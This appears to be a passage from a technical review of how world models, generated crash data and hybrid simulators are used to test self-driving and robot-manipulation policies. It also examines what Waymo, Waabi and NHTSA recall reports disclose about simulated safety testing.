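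The evidence on dangerous driving is weaker. Fifteen people compared videos of unsafe manoeuvres and preferred the full model to both Vista and the version without CARLA data. In another test, each model helped choose between two planned paths, one that succeeded and one that failed, in 300 NAVSIM scenes. Judging from the average scores, the choice was right in about 63 percent of scenes with Vista, 74 percent with ReSim without CARLA data and 78 percent with the full model. Most of the full model's advantage over Vista therefore came from changes other than the CARLA data, and the four-point gain from adding that data could be due to chance.

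A model trained this way may also copy the simulator's mistakes. This risk may be smaller for ReSim because most of its training video is real, and its ability to follow paths carried over to real scenes. But path errors and viewers' preferences don't show whether a generated car rebounds from an impact the way a real car would. Yang and colleagues warn that the model may still hallucinate in complex scenes with several road users.

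Simulated attacks also need filtering. *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nexus, which generates the movements of traffic on a map instead of video. The team reconstructed recordings from nuPlan, a large collection of driving logs, in a simulator and made a nearby vehicle attack the ego vehicle by giving it the path most likely to cause a collision. Only 36.9 percent of the results contained a valid collision. Automatic checks removed failed attacks, off-road driving and impossible moves such as a U-turn on the spot, leaving 540 hours of dangerous traffic.

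Adding these data reduced Nexus's average position error from 1.44 to 1.32 when it had to steer vehicles towards given goals. When it generated traffic freely, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 3.17 to 2.76 percent, even though the added data contained attacks. But *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) later found that only 32 percent of Nexus's nuPlan scenes were free of collisions, off-road driving and impossible motion. Correcting the movements during generation raised this to 72 percent without retraining.

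Zhou and colleagues also used Nexus to train a planner that otherwise had only three hours of real driving data. The next table shows results from tests in which the other vehicles react to the planner. A higher collision score means fewer collisions.

| Training data | Overall score | Collision score | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 48.1 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| With 3 times as much generated traffic | 46.6 | 75.8 | 86.3 |
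| With 30 times as much | 56.5 | 78.9 | 92.6 |
| With 60 times as much | 57.9 | 79.5 | 92.0 |

The overall score rose by 20 percent, but the collision score never returned to its original level. The researchers explain that a planner trained on little real data tends to drive slowly, which helps it avoid collisions. When the other vehicles replayed recorded paths instead, the largest amount of generated traffic improved the collision score from 72.5 to 76.5.

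### Variants of situations found in driving logs

*World Engine* (2026) uses generated dangerous scenarios to improve a driving policy, not to make a world model more accurate. It has a trained policy plan a path through each recorded scene and keeps the scenes where the human driver avoided a crash but the planned path hits something or leaves the road. This partly avoids survivorship bias, because the log only has to contain the dangerous situation, not a crash.

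The search found 5,340 such scenes, about one in ten of those examined. The team reconstructed them in 3D so the cameras could follow a new path, and used a learned traffic model to vary how other vehicles behaved. They then trained the policy in these scenes with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The table compares this method with simpler kinds of further training. The results for common scenes come from open-loop tests, and the last two columns come from closed-loop tests in 288 rare scenes.

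| Further training on | Score in common scenes | Rare scenes completed safely | Progress in rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Rare recordings | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive runs | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive runs with varied traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

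The full method cut failures in rare scenes from 26 to 11 percent and improved the score in common scenes. Synthetic replays prevented nearly as many failures, but the policy made much less progress and did worse in common scenes. Rare recordings alone did not improve closed-loop safety, though they raised the open-loop score on rare scenes from 47 to 59.

The researchers chose the test scenes because baseline models tend to fail in them, which puts the original policy at a disadvantage. This selection alone cannot explain the result, since further training on common recordings did not make the policy safer in the same scenes. But the tests ran in the same simulator that produced the training runs, so the policy may have learned some of the simulator's quirks.

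The team then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, mixing one million generated clips with five million from ordinary driving. In Huawei's own simulator, collisions fell by 45.5 percent in 643 rare cut-in tests. In rare interactions, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 percent. Across 10,986 common tests, collisions fell by 13.2 percent with moving objects and 20 percent with stationary ones, so these results show no loss on ordinary driving either. On the road, the improved policy drove about 200 kilometres without an intervention, while the original needed one. That distance is too short to compare their safety, because having no interventions over 200 kilometres only rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about one per 67 kilometres.

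A generated variant usually stays close to the situation it is based on. *World Engine* reports that its search cannot find a type of danger that the logs don't contain. The 3D reconstruction also gets worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the traffic model is less reliable for pedestrians and cyclists.

AdvScene, described in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), searches more widely by generating the starting arrangement of the traffic. A diffusion model learns realistic scenes and how to insert another vehicle into them. Reinforcement learning then trains it to choose insertions that lead to danger when the same driving policy controls every vehicle, so the danger comes from the starting arrangement rather than from a driver who sets out to cause a crash. The method can produce situations that nobody has recorded, but their realism depends on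 what the diffusion model learned from ordinary traffic.

### Missed grasps and altered robot movements

In robotics, a small change to a successful movement can create a realistic failure. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator and shifted the arm before the gripper closed. The simulator then computed how the object moved under gravity and contact. If the object barely rose, the team kept the run as a missed grasp.

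These failures made up 10 percent of the data in the final round of training, which otherwise used recordings from the real robot under test. Across three policies and four tasks, the correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The lines that the team fitted to the results show a larger effect:

| Real success rate | Predicted without failure data | Predicted with failure data |
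|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

On these lines, predictions were too high for policies with a real success rate below about 77 percent before the change, and only for those below about 59 percent afterwards. Predictions improved most for the weakest policies but became slightly too low for strong ones. The real success rates are uncertain, however, because the 200 robot trials average only about 17 per combination of policy and task.

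The simulated failures came from a different robot, which suggests that a model can learn what a missed grasp looks like without copying every detail of the simulator. After training with the failure data, the model showed a banana staying on the table when an empty gripper rose. The team describes this procedure only for missed grasps, so the results are weaker evidence about objects that slip or fall later.

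In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the end position of a recorded arm movement and had the world model, rather than a physics simulator, generate the result. No recording shows what would have happened, but some mistakes are obvious, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. People labelled faults in generated videos, and the researchers used these labels to train a VLM that scores how likely a new video is to contain a fault. They then used reinforcement learning to train the world model to generate videos with fewer apparent faults. For unaltered movements, the generated video also had to stay close to the recorded one.

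Three annotators then checked 160 videos of altered movements. The share with an interaction fault fell from 48.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share with an object fault fell from 31.9 to 3.1 percent. On recorded movements, most measures improved slightly, but a combined video score fell from 72.8 to 72.5. GE-Sim 2.0, a competing model without this training, had interaction faults in 7.5 percent of videos, which is only two more videos than DreamTrue.

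A video with no visible fault can still show the wrong outcome, such as an object that stays on the table after a grasp that should have worked. Training a model to avoid visible faults could therefore make it show some successes as failures. The error in DreamTrue's predicted success rates fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, which is reassuring because this measure also counts successes wrongly shown as failures.

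PlayWorld (March 2026) instead learns from a robot's autonomous play, in which failures occur naturally, so it needs neither simulated contact nor a model trained to score plausibility. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with real success, but they could still overestimate success rates. The robot may also fail in different ways and at different rates during play than under the policy being tested.

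### More danger or correct frequencies

Suppose a car waiting at a side road pulls out in front of the ego vehicle once in 1,000 encounters. Developers add examples until this event is 100 times as common in the training data. There are now 100 dangerous encounters for every 999 safe ones, and a model that learns these proportions makes the car pull out in 9.1 percent of rollouts, which is 91 times too often. More generally, making the dangerous examples *k* times as common multiplies the learned odds by *k*:

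odds in the model = *k* × natural odds

Developers could give each dangerous example a weight of 1/*k*, which corrects their frequency as importance weights do. The added examples would still bring variety, but together they would influence training no more than the few original ones did. Coverage-aware sampling involves the same compromise when it draws rare situations more often.

The distortion matters much less when the inputs already determine the outcome. A car that accelerates towards a stationary truck three metres ahead will hit it, however many such clips the training data contains. The ReSim team uses this by always giving the model the planned path with CARLA clips, but with only half of the NAVSIM clips. Yang and colleagues argue that the model cannot predict a dangerous manoeuvre from past frames alone, and that training on one without its path would interfere with how the model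 learns normal driving.

Camera images and commands don't always determine whether a grasp will hold. If 70 of 100 identical-looking grasps succeed, adding 30 simulated drops lowers the success rate in the data from 70 to 54 percent. The slightly low predictions for strong policies in ProWorld could reflect this kind of shift, but 12 data points are too few to tell.

Crash frequencies can also be wrong for reasons other than added dangerous data. Even after the attack data had reduced collisions, 2.76 percent of Nexus's freely moving vehicles collided within eight seconds. If real vehicles travel at 30 miles an hour and crash once every 500,000 miles, about 1 in 7.5 million would crash in that time, so the model's rate is roughly 200,000 times too high. A correction that pushes overlapping vehicles apart halved the model's rate to 1.38 percent, but in a policy test it could also erase a collision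 that the policy had caused.

For policy training, the exact frequency of dangerous events matters less than including enough ordinary driving. To estimate a crash rate, a tester can use a model trained on extra dangerous events to predict the outcome of an action in a given scene, and take the frequency of such scenes from traffic data or crash records. The model still needs a low false collision rate in ordinary scenes, but neither *Ctrl-Crash* nor *ReSim* reports this rate.

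## Experiments that add 3D geometry, occupancy or a physics engine

A world model trained on extra crash footage still has to learn that a car continues to exist behind a truck and that two cars cannot occupy the same space. To reduce what the video model must learn, several teams have added a separate component that tracks positions, shapes or contacts. The video model then turns this information into camera images.

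| Added component | What it keeps | Fault it can prevent | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulator | A list of road users with positions and speeds | A vehicle drops out of the scene, or a collision goes unrecorded | How the other drivers behave |
| 3D memory or reconstruction | The fixed surroundings and the shapes of recorded vehicles | A building or parked van changes when the ego vehicle turns back | How vehicles move and collide |
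| Occupancy grid predicted before the image | A map of filled space at each moment | Two cameras show one vehicle in different places | The grid, because a learned model predicts it |
| Physics engine | Solid bodies with masses and contact forces | Solid objects pass through each other | Masses, friction and soft materials |

These protections apply to the stored scene, so they help the policy only if the video model renders what the component supplies, which some video models fail to do.

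### A car cuts in and touches the ego vehicle

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second when a car in the next lane starts to move sideways towards it at 0.8 metres per second. The gap between their sides is 1.2 metres, so they touch after 1.5 seconds if the policy does nothing.

At ten frames a second, a pure video model generates 15 frames in that time without measuring the gap. The other car may straighten and stay in its lane, as most cars in the training data do. It may also fade away, or slide past the camera as if the ego vehicle were narrower than it is. A tester judging the outcome from the video would count all three as safe.

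In a hybrid with a traffic simulator, both cars are boxes with known positions, so the simulator registers the contact at 1.5 seconds even if the video shows a clear gap. But the policy still reacts only to the video, so a rendering error that would hide a crash in a pure video model can cause one in the hybrid. If the video model draws the other car too late or too faintly, the policy may fail to brake, and the test records a collision that the policy would have avoided on the road.

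A traffic simulator can end the run at contact, but showing what happens next requires a physics engine. If the cars have equal masses and stay pressed together, each moves sideways at 0.4 metres per second just after the impact. The engine calculates this movement, so the video model only has to draw it.

### DriveArena: a traffic simulator with a video model

*DRIVEARENA* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a hybrid of this kind. Its traffic simulator uses road maps from OpenStreetMap, moves every vehicle ten times a second and checks for collisions. A diffusion model generates the surrounding camera views from the road layout and the vehicles' bounding boxes. The policy receives new images twice a second, so in the cut-in example it would get only two between the start of the manoeuvre and the contact.

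The team measured how well the generated images show the scene by running the perception part of UniAD, an established driving system, on real and generated versions of the same nuScenes scenes. UniAD's 3D detection score was 16.1 on the generated images and 31.2 on real images reduced to a similar resolution. The simulator's list of vehicles was complete, but UniAD detected them much less accurately in the generated images.

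UniAD's planning score was 0.910 on the original recordings and 0.902 on the generated versions. This similarity is weaker evidence of realism than it seems because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, UniAD relies heavily on the ego vehicle's own motion. In closed-loop tests on four new routes, UniAD completed an average of 13.7 percent of the route and VAD, another driving system, completed 4.6 percent. Both usually failed at the first junction where they had to turn. The routes have no matching trials in a reference environment, so the failures could come from the policies, the images or both.

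The team also notes that its video model is worse at keeping geometry consistent than methods that reconstruct the scene in 3D.

### Storing the scene in 3D

*Point as Skeleton* adds a stored 3D scene to a similar loop. Wong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Point as Skeleton*, start from a recorded drive with cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser:

1. Before the test, software colours the lidar points from the camera images and separates them into the background and individual vehicles.
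2. During the test, the nuPlan traffic simulator updates the position of the ego vehicle and the other road users.
3. The software moves the stored points to match and projects them into each camera as a rough coloured picture and a depth map.
4. The video model completes the picture, and the policy receives it.

A recording often shows only one side of a car, so the depth map uses a complete template for each type of vehicle, such as a saloon or an SUV. The method reached an FVD of 69.5 on nuScenes, compared with 185.3 for DriveArena, which used the same base image generator and resolution. Part of the gain may come from a new way of generating frames that keeps the simulator's forecasts of later traffic out of the model's memory.

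WAM-Sim stores pictures tied to places and vehicles instead of a full 3D model. It retrieves a reference photograph for each stretch of road and keeps a few image crops of every road user. Generated frames can't overwrite this memory, so their errors can't accumulate in it. *WAM-Sim0.1* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory separately from a later reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded video that automatic judges scored as sharp, recognisable and physically plausible.

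| Version | Consistency of road users | Consistency of background | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.646 | 0.863 | 51.5 |
| Memory only | 0.678 | 0.905 | 50.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.652 | 0.861 | 54.7 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.910 | 56.0 |

Memory made the scene more consistent but not more physically plausible. A van stored in memory can keep its colour and shape and still drive through a wall. In minute-long runs, the complete system had an FVD of 138, compared with 287 for a model that received only trajectories, but its speed fell from 8.0 to 6.9 frames a second. With the memory, only 54 percent of road users that reappeared after being hidden passed the study's identity check, compared with 46 percent without it.

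### Gen-NCAP: new hazards in reconstructed streets

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios from the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. It reconstructs streets from 47 nuScenes recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs that software can render from a new viewpoint. A tester describes a hazard in words, one model generates the object in 3D, GPT-4o sets its size and path, and the simulator places it in the street. A video model then repairs blur and mismatches between the object and its background, using only the current and past frames so it can run in a closed loop.

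The repair lowered FID from 78.0 to 48.5 and FVD from 952 to 817. Difix, an existing repair method, achieved a similar FID of 52.6 but raised FVD to 1,113, probably because it treats frames separately and makes the video less steady. Both metrics measure visual quality, so they don't show whether the repair changed which policies crashed.

The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types. Each of four driving systems crashed in 85 to 88 percent of them. With this many scenarios, each rate is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the systems by collision rate.

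The benchmark's own score takes severity into account:

score = 100 / (1 + *ksv*)

where *k* depends on the type of object, *s* is its size and *v* is the ego vehicle's speed at impact. A run without a collision scores 100. Using the ego vehicle's speed instead of the relative speed gives odd results. In the cut-in example, the score would treat a light touch between two cars moving at almost the same speed as a 15-metre-per-second impact. If the ego vehicle had stopped, any collision would score 100.

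GPT-4o also chooses the path from a description, so a real car may not be able to drive that path even if the picture looks convincing. The scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses, but their crash rates are a poor estimate of how often a policy would crash on the road.

### Predicting occupancy before the picture

An occupancy model predicts the occupancy grid for each future time step and labels the filled cells, for example as road, vehicle or building. The video model then draws every camera view from the same grid. If a car cuts in, the front and side views are both drawn using the same position for that car.

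*GenieDrive* (2025) generates about 20 seconds of multi-camera video this way, and users can insert or remove an object by editing the grid. But the grid alone doesn't keep an object's appearance consistent across cameras. When the developers removed the part of the video model that compares camera views, the same vehicle looked different from one view to the next.

An occupancy model can drift like a video model, and the errors in its grid will then appear in every camera view. In *AnyScene* (2026), the occupancy model normally trains with correct past grids as input. Without them, errors built up quickly when the model ran on its own output, and its agreement with the recorded grids (mIoU) fell from 19.6 to 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

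Some of these systems are also given much of the information they are supposed to predict. *LO-World* (2026), whose predicted grids can serve as input to GenieDrive's video generator, takes layouts derived from road users' bounding boxes and a map. A vehicle may persist in such a test because the tester supplied its box rather than because the occupancy model retained it.

An occupancy grid may not show light contact if its cells are too large. With cells 40 centimetres wide, the grid may look the same whether a car cutting in misses the ego vehicle by 20 centimetres or touches it. Two overlapping cars may also merge into one block of filled cells, because the grid has no rule that keeps separate bodies apart.

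Occupancy still seems to help improve how generated video looks. *Scaling Up Occupancy-centric Driving Scene Generation* (2025) found that images rendered from the occupancy grid improved video quality more than the other inputs it tested. This result doesn't show whether a policy would be evaluated correctly.

### PhyGenesis: correcting impossible paths

A policy or traffic simulator may plan paths on which two cars pass through each other. PhyGenesis corrects such paths before it generates video. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, trained the correcting network on crashes from the CARLA simulator. For each crash, they kept the paths up to the impact and extended them at the same velocity, so that the cars passed through each other or through an obstacle. The network learned to turn these impossible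 paths into the motion that CARLA's physics engine had calculated.

In the cut-in example, the network would receive two paths that overlap after 1.5 seconds and should return two cars that push each other aside. It also predicts height and tilt, which a flat path leaves out. A standard output layer smoothed the sudden loss of speed at impact, so the team added one that predicts each time step separately. Errors around the collision count ten times as much in training. A second network, trained on 9.7 hours of simulated incidents and 4.6 hours of real driving, then generates six camera views of the corrected motion.

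Because no physics engine runs during the test, PhyGenesis learns to avoid overlaps but cannot rule them out. The correction reduced the average error in vehicle motion from 1.78 to 0.65 for incidents involving the ego vehicle, and from 1.05 to 0.86 for those centred on another vehicle. Removing either part of the method made the video less like the reference footage:

| Version | FVD, ego-vehicle incidents | FVD, other-vehicle incidents | Physics score, ego-vehicle incidents | Physics score, other-vehicle incidents |
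|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.5 | 77.8 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Without path correction | 116.5 | 89.3 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Without simulated incidents in video training | 82.4 | 89.8 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For incidents involving the ego vehicle, correcting the impossible paths mattered more than the extra training video. The physics score assigned by a VLM judge is a less useful guide. When Zhou and colleagues gave three older models the true paths instead of the impossible ones, the models' physics scores on these incidents changed by no more than 0.02. Only one of the four ratings behind the score covers whether objects pass through each other.

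The test also favors PhyGenesis because the impossible paths in the CARLA tests come from the same procedure as those in its training, while the older models had trained mainly on ordinary driving. The results include neither collision recall nor a measure of momentum like CrashTwin's. A tester would need to know how often the correction keeps collisions that the policy's actions should cause, since moving the cars apart too early would erase the crash.

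### Computing contact for robots

SimPWM puts a simulator inside each robot rollout. Liao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation*, replaced a full physics engine with a few fixed rules:

1. Software builds a 3D model of the robot and represents nearby objects as points, using the first camera frame.
2. The recorded commands move the robot's arm.
3. If the gripper closes around enough points, the object attaches to it and moves with it.
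4. If the gripper opens, the object falls until it touches something.
5. The software renders this rough scene, and a video model turns it into realistic video.

Since the simulator's state is explicit, the researchers could test whether the video follows it. They froze the simulated objects while the arm moved as recorded, so the correct video would show the arm rising and the object staying on the table. These are the results for 96 recordings of rigid objects:

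| Video model and training examples | Object lifted, normal simulation | Object lifted, objects frozen |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3, only examples that agree with the simulation | 42% | 10% |
| MiniMax-H3, all examples | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmos-Transfer 2.5, all examples | 55% | 44% |
| LTX-2.3, only examples that agree with the simulation | 57% | 49% |

LTX-2.3 still showed the object rising in about half of the videos, although the simulator had left it on the table. In the training video, an object nearly always rises with a closed gripper, so the model can predict the lift from the arm alone. In a hybrid system, the simulator may therefore compute the right outcome while the video model shows the policy the wrong one. Liao and colleagues recommend choosing a video model that passes this test and training it only on examples that agree with the simulation.

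The simulator's rules would make a policy that grips too weakly look better than it is, because an object can't slip once it attaches to the gripper. The 300-gram mug from the earlier example would stay in the gripper at 3.5 newtons as well as at 4. The simulator also made the same grasp as the real robot in only about 70 percent of recordings.

RehearsalWorld (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rehearse in 3D, Render in 2D*) combines a learned 3D prediction with physical constraints. First, a pretrained model called PointWorld predicts how points in the scene will move. RehearsalWorld then groups the points into objects, holds the contact points to the gripper during a grasp, limits stretching and penetration, and applies approximate gravity. Finally, a video model draws the scene.

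For rigid objects, the drift between the object and the gripper fell from 76 to 12 millimetres. Across all object types, removing the memory of the grasp increased the drift from 14 to 71 millimetres. With the same video generator, people rated the plausibility of contact at 4.22 out of 5 with the constraints and 3.88 without them. Their ratings of visual naturalness barely differed.

RehearsalWorld's remaining error is large for a policy test. The moving points of rigid objects ended up an average of 48 millimetres from their recorded positions, and in *WorldFailBench* a shift of 40 millimetres was enough to turn a policy's success into failure. RehearsalWorld also keeps the contact points fixed to the gripper, so it may hide slips as SimPWM does.

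### What the added structure costs

Someone has to supply the information that the added geometry, occupancy or physics component needs. For a crash, this includes each vehicle's mass, tyre grip and shape. Even a small robot scene depends on an accurate camera position. When Liao and colleagues used the camera data stored with the recordings instead of recalculating the position, the share of matching grasps fell from 69.5 to 55.3 percent.

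Reconstructions, including those in *World Engine*, get worse away from the recorded route. If the ego vehicle swerves to avoid a car cutting in, its cameras may face the unfilmed back of a parked van. *M4World* (2026) describes the same limit for unseen areas and uncommon conditions. *Point as Skeleton* fills such gaps with vehicle templates and generated pixels, which look complete but may not match the real street.

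Human reactions are also difficult to write as rules. A real driver who notices the ego vehicle may abandon the cut-in, brake or sound the horn. nuPlan can control other cars with a formula that sets their speed mainly from the gap to the car ahead, but the formula does not model a driver changing their mind. In the published tests of *Point as Skeleton*, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Pedestrians are even harder to describe with rules. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that pedestrians moved more naturally in generated video than in a 3D reconstruction.

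Soft objects cause similar trouble for robot world models. SimPWM moves cloth and rope as if they were rigid and relies on the video model to make them hang properly. It has no rules for pushing, pouring or folding.

### Built-in structure or broad video training

Chen and Zhu argue that world models need explicit geometry and physical constraints because output can look realistic even when its dynamics are impossible. They note that some models build the equations of rigid-body motion into the network, but they consider learned physical intuition perhaps the most promising route for general-purpose AI. Their example is V-JEPA, a model trained to predict abstract features of video, which can learn concepts such as object permanence without a physics engine.

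The opposing view is that a simulator contains only what engineers have put into it. Suppose a mattress slides off a van, folds in the wind and lands across two lanes. A traffic simulator that represents cars and people as boxes has no mattress, and a rigid-body engine would not fold one. A video model's training footage, if varied enough, may include something similar. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) makes a related argument about robots: physics simulators model soft bodies poorly and often use simplified shapes, while video models can learn from recordings without action labels.

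The SimPWM experiments allow a fairly direct comparison because only the rough guide given to the video model changed, while the model, training data and number of steps stayed the same. The researchers counted pick-ups in 133 recordings in which the real robot lifted something, and measured the shape of held soft objects in 24 recordings.

| Guide for the video model | Pick-ups missed | Correct object picked up | Shape of soft objects (higher is better) |
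|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 5% | 0.436 |
| Robot only | 54% | 36% | 0.533 |
| Robot and objects, learned motion (PointWorld) | 46% | 39% | 0.546 |
| Robot and objects, fixed rules | 38% | 44% | 0.507 |

The fixed rules reduced missed pick-ups the most, but of the three guided versions they gave cloth and rope the worst shapes. The learned motion did better on soft objects, though 24 recordings are too few to be confident about the difference. Most of the improvement over no guide came from showing the robot's position, which doesn't require modelling contact.

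Another result favours learned models. When the gripper never closed, Ctrl-World, which has no simulator, wrongly showed an object being lifted in 7 percent of videos, compared with 16 percent for the best SimPWM version and 44 percent for the LTX-2.3 version. However, unlike the other two, Ctrl-World had trained on most of the test recordings.

These experiments all involve ordinary grasping, so they don't test the main claim for broad training, which is that it covers events nobody scripted. Researchers could test that claim by building versions of one pretrained video model with and without a simulator. They could then run both on recordings of events missing from both the simulator's rules and the extra training data, such as falling cargo or animals on the road. They would need to compare each version's predictions with what really happened, and include recordings that ended safely so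 that a model couldn't do well by always predicting a crash.

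## What companies and regulators disclose about simulated safety tests

Most of the models described so far come from research papers that report at least some of the models' errors. Waymo, which already carries passengers in driverless cars, introduced its world model in February 2026 with example videos but no error rates.

### What Waymo has published

The Waymo World Model is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo says most driving simulators of this kind learn only from a company's own road recordings, whereas Genie 3 first learned from a very large and varied collection of video. Further training taught it to generate camera images and lidar data that match Waymo's sensors. Engineers can set the ego vehicle's actions, arrange the road layout, traffic signals and other road users, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words.

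The aim is to simulate situations that the fleet never recorded, such as a lion, a truck blocking the road and facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Training on a wide range of video is a reasonable way to address thin coverage in the fleet's recordings. But when nobody has recorded anything similar, there is nothing to compare the generated scene with.

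Waymo can also rerun a recorded drive with a different action, for example to check whether the car could safely have gone instead of yielding. The answer depends on how closely the generated car follows the new command and on how the other drivers respond. Waymo reports that its model stays realistic on new routes where 3D reconstructions break down, but supports this only with videos.

| Question about the simulator | Evidence in the February announcement |
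|---|---|
| Does the generated car follow its commands? | Example videos |
| Do road users follow the specified layout? | Example videos |
| Does a long run stay stable? | Example videos at four times normal speed |
| What share of real collisions does it reproduce? | None |
| How often does it generate a false collision? | None |
| Do policies get the same results as on the road? | None |

In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) described closed-loop simulation as a way to test and validate the driving system, and linked to the February announcement. It mentioned tens of billions of simulated miles, but not how many came from the world model. Simulating more miles would not make up for crashes that the simulator consistently misses.

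The same post describes the Waymo Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving both on the road and in simulation. Waymo says that without it, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". An independent critic helps avoid that, but it can't easily compensate for a faulty simulator. If a simulated pedestrian vanishes just before the car would have hit them, the critic may not flag the driving.

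### The limits of Genie 3

DeepMind was more specific about the weaknesses of the underlying model. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, listed five:

- An agent can directly perform only a limited range of actions.
- Interactions between several independent agents are hard to model accurately.
- The model cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Text is often legible only if the prompt supplies it.
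- A run can last a few minutes, not hours.

They also wrote that errors tend to accumulate and that the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute.

Two of these limits matter particularly for driving, because traffic consists of independent agents who respond to one another and a car needs to read signs. If the letters on a generated ramp-closure sign are unreadable, a policy may drive past it in the simulation even though it would have obeyed the real sign.

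Waymo's adaptation may have removed some of these weaknesses. Its engineers can specify how other road users behave, and a simulation can start from a real recording, which gives the model accurate information about the location. But the February announcement does not address each limitation on DeepMind's list, so readers cannot tell which ones remain.

### How Waabi's paired test works

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, has published a figure for how closely its simulator, Waabi World, matches the road. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7 percent and describes the method:

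1. A truck drives a real route under the control of a particular software version.
2. Waabi builds a digital copy of the situation, including the other road users, the weather and the road surface.
3. The copy supplies the opening moments of a simulation, and the same software then drives in a closed loop, usually for tens of seconds.
4. The evaluator compares the truck's path in the simulation with its path on the road.

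The score is

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

A paired test is much better than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun gives the example of a system that brakes hard equally often in the simulator and on the road, but for imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and pieces of tyre on the road. The totals would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real events. A paired test would detect the difference, and unlike FVD, it measures what the policy does.

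The published score is hard to interpret, however, because the post does not define what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a score of 99.7 percent would mean that a truck covering 500 metres in 20 seconds is off by an average of 1.5 metres. An error of that size is only 0.06 seconds of driving if it is along the road, but would put the truck about a metre into the next lane if it is sideways.

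An average can also hide a few large errors. Suppose the relative distance is 0.2 percent in 99 tests and 10 percent in the hundredth. The score is still 99.7 percent, even though the simulated truck ended up far from the real one in that last test, perhaps because only one of them braked.

Urtasun does not give the number of tests or break the error down by type of situation. The five examples are highway lane changes, merges and an exit, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8 percent. None is a crash or an emergency stop. Because every pair needs a real run, the method is least useful for the dangerous events that Urtasun considers unethical to stage. If all the road runs ended safely, the test can reveal false collisions in the simulator, but not whether it would miss a real one.

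The 99.7 percent result is for Waabi World, a simulator that explicitly models other drivers' behaviour, the sensors and the delay in the truck's computer. Urtasun notes that the same test would work for a model that generates sensor data directly, but such a model would need its own score. She calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving, which is too strong a claim for an average without a sample size, but she is right to call for every company to publish such a figure.

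Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Waabi also claims its simulator is accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads. Proving this claim would require evidence about rare crashes as well as ordinary highway driving.

### Standing water and closed freeways

Waymo recalled its driving software twice in the spring of 2026. Recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, give the dates and the total number of cars with the affected software, not the number that failed.

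| | Standing water | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Events described | One, on 20 April | One on 11 April, five on 19 April, seven on 18 May |
| Decision to recall | 24 April | 8 June |
| First response | Limits on where and when cars drive | Limits on freeway driving |
| Later remedy | Still in development in the May report | New software in every driverless car by 29 June |

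In the first case, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from places where this might happen again.

In the freeway events, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software recognises construction zones better, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on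 25 June.

Both reports leave the field for the cause blank, and neither mentions simulation. It is tempting to connect the first recall with the flooded cul-de-sac that Waymo had shown in February, but the recalls do not reveal whether the world model was at fault. The video shows that the model could draw a flood. It does not show that Waymo tested this software on a flooded road with faster traffic, or what happened if it did. Several explanations fit the flood report, and different records would distinguish them:

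| Possible explanation | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Waymo had not simulated a flood on a faster road | The list of test scenarios, with dates and software versions |
| The generated water looked different to the car's sensors | Generated camera and lidar data beside the data from 20 April |
| The simulated car drove into the water, and the run still passed | The scoring rules and the verdict on each run |
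| The test revealed the fault before 20 April | The list of known faults and the decision to release the software |

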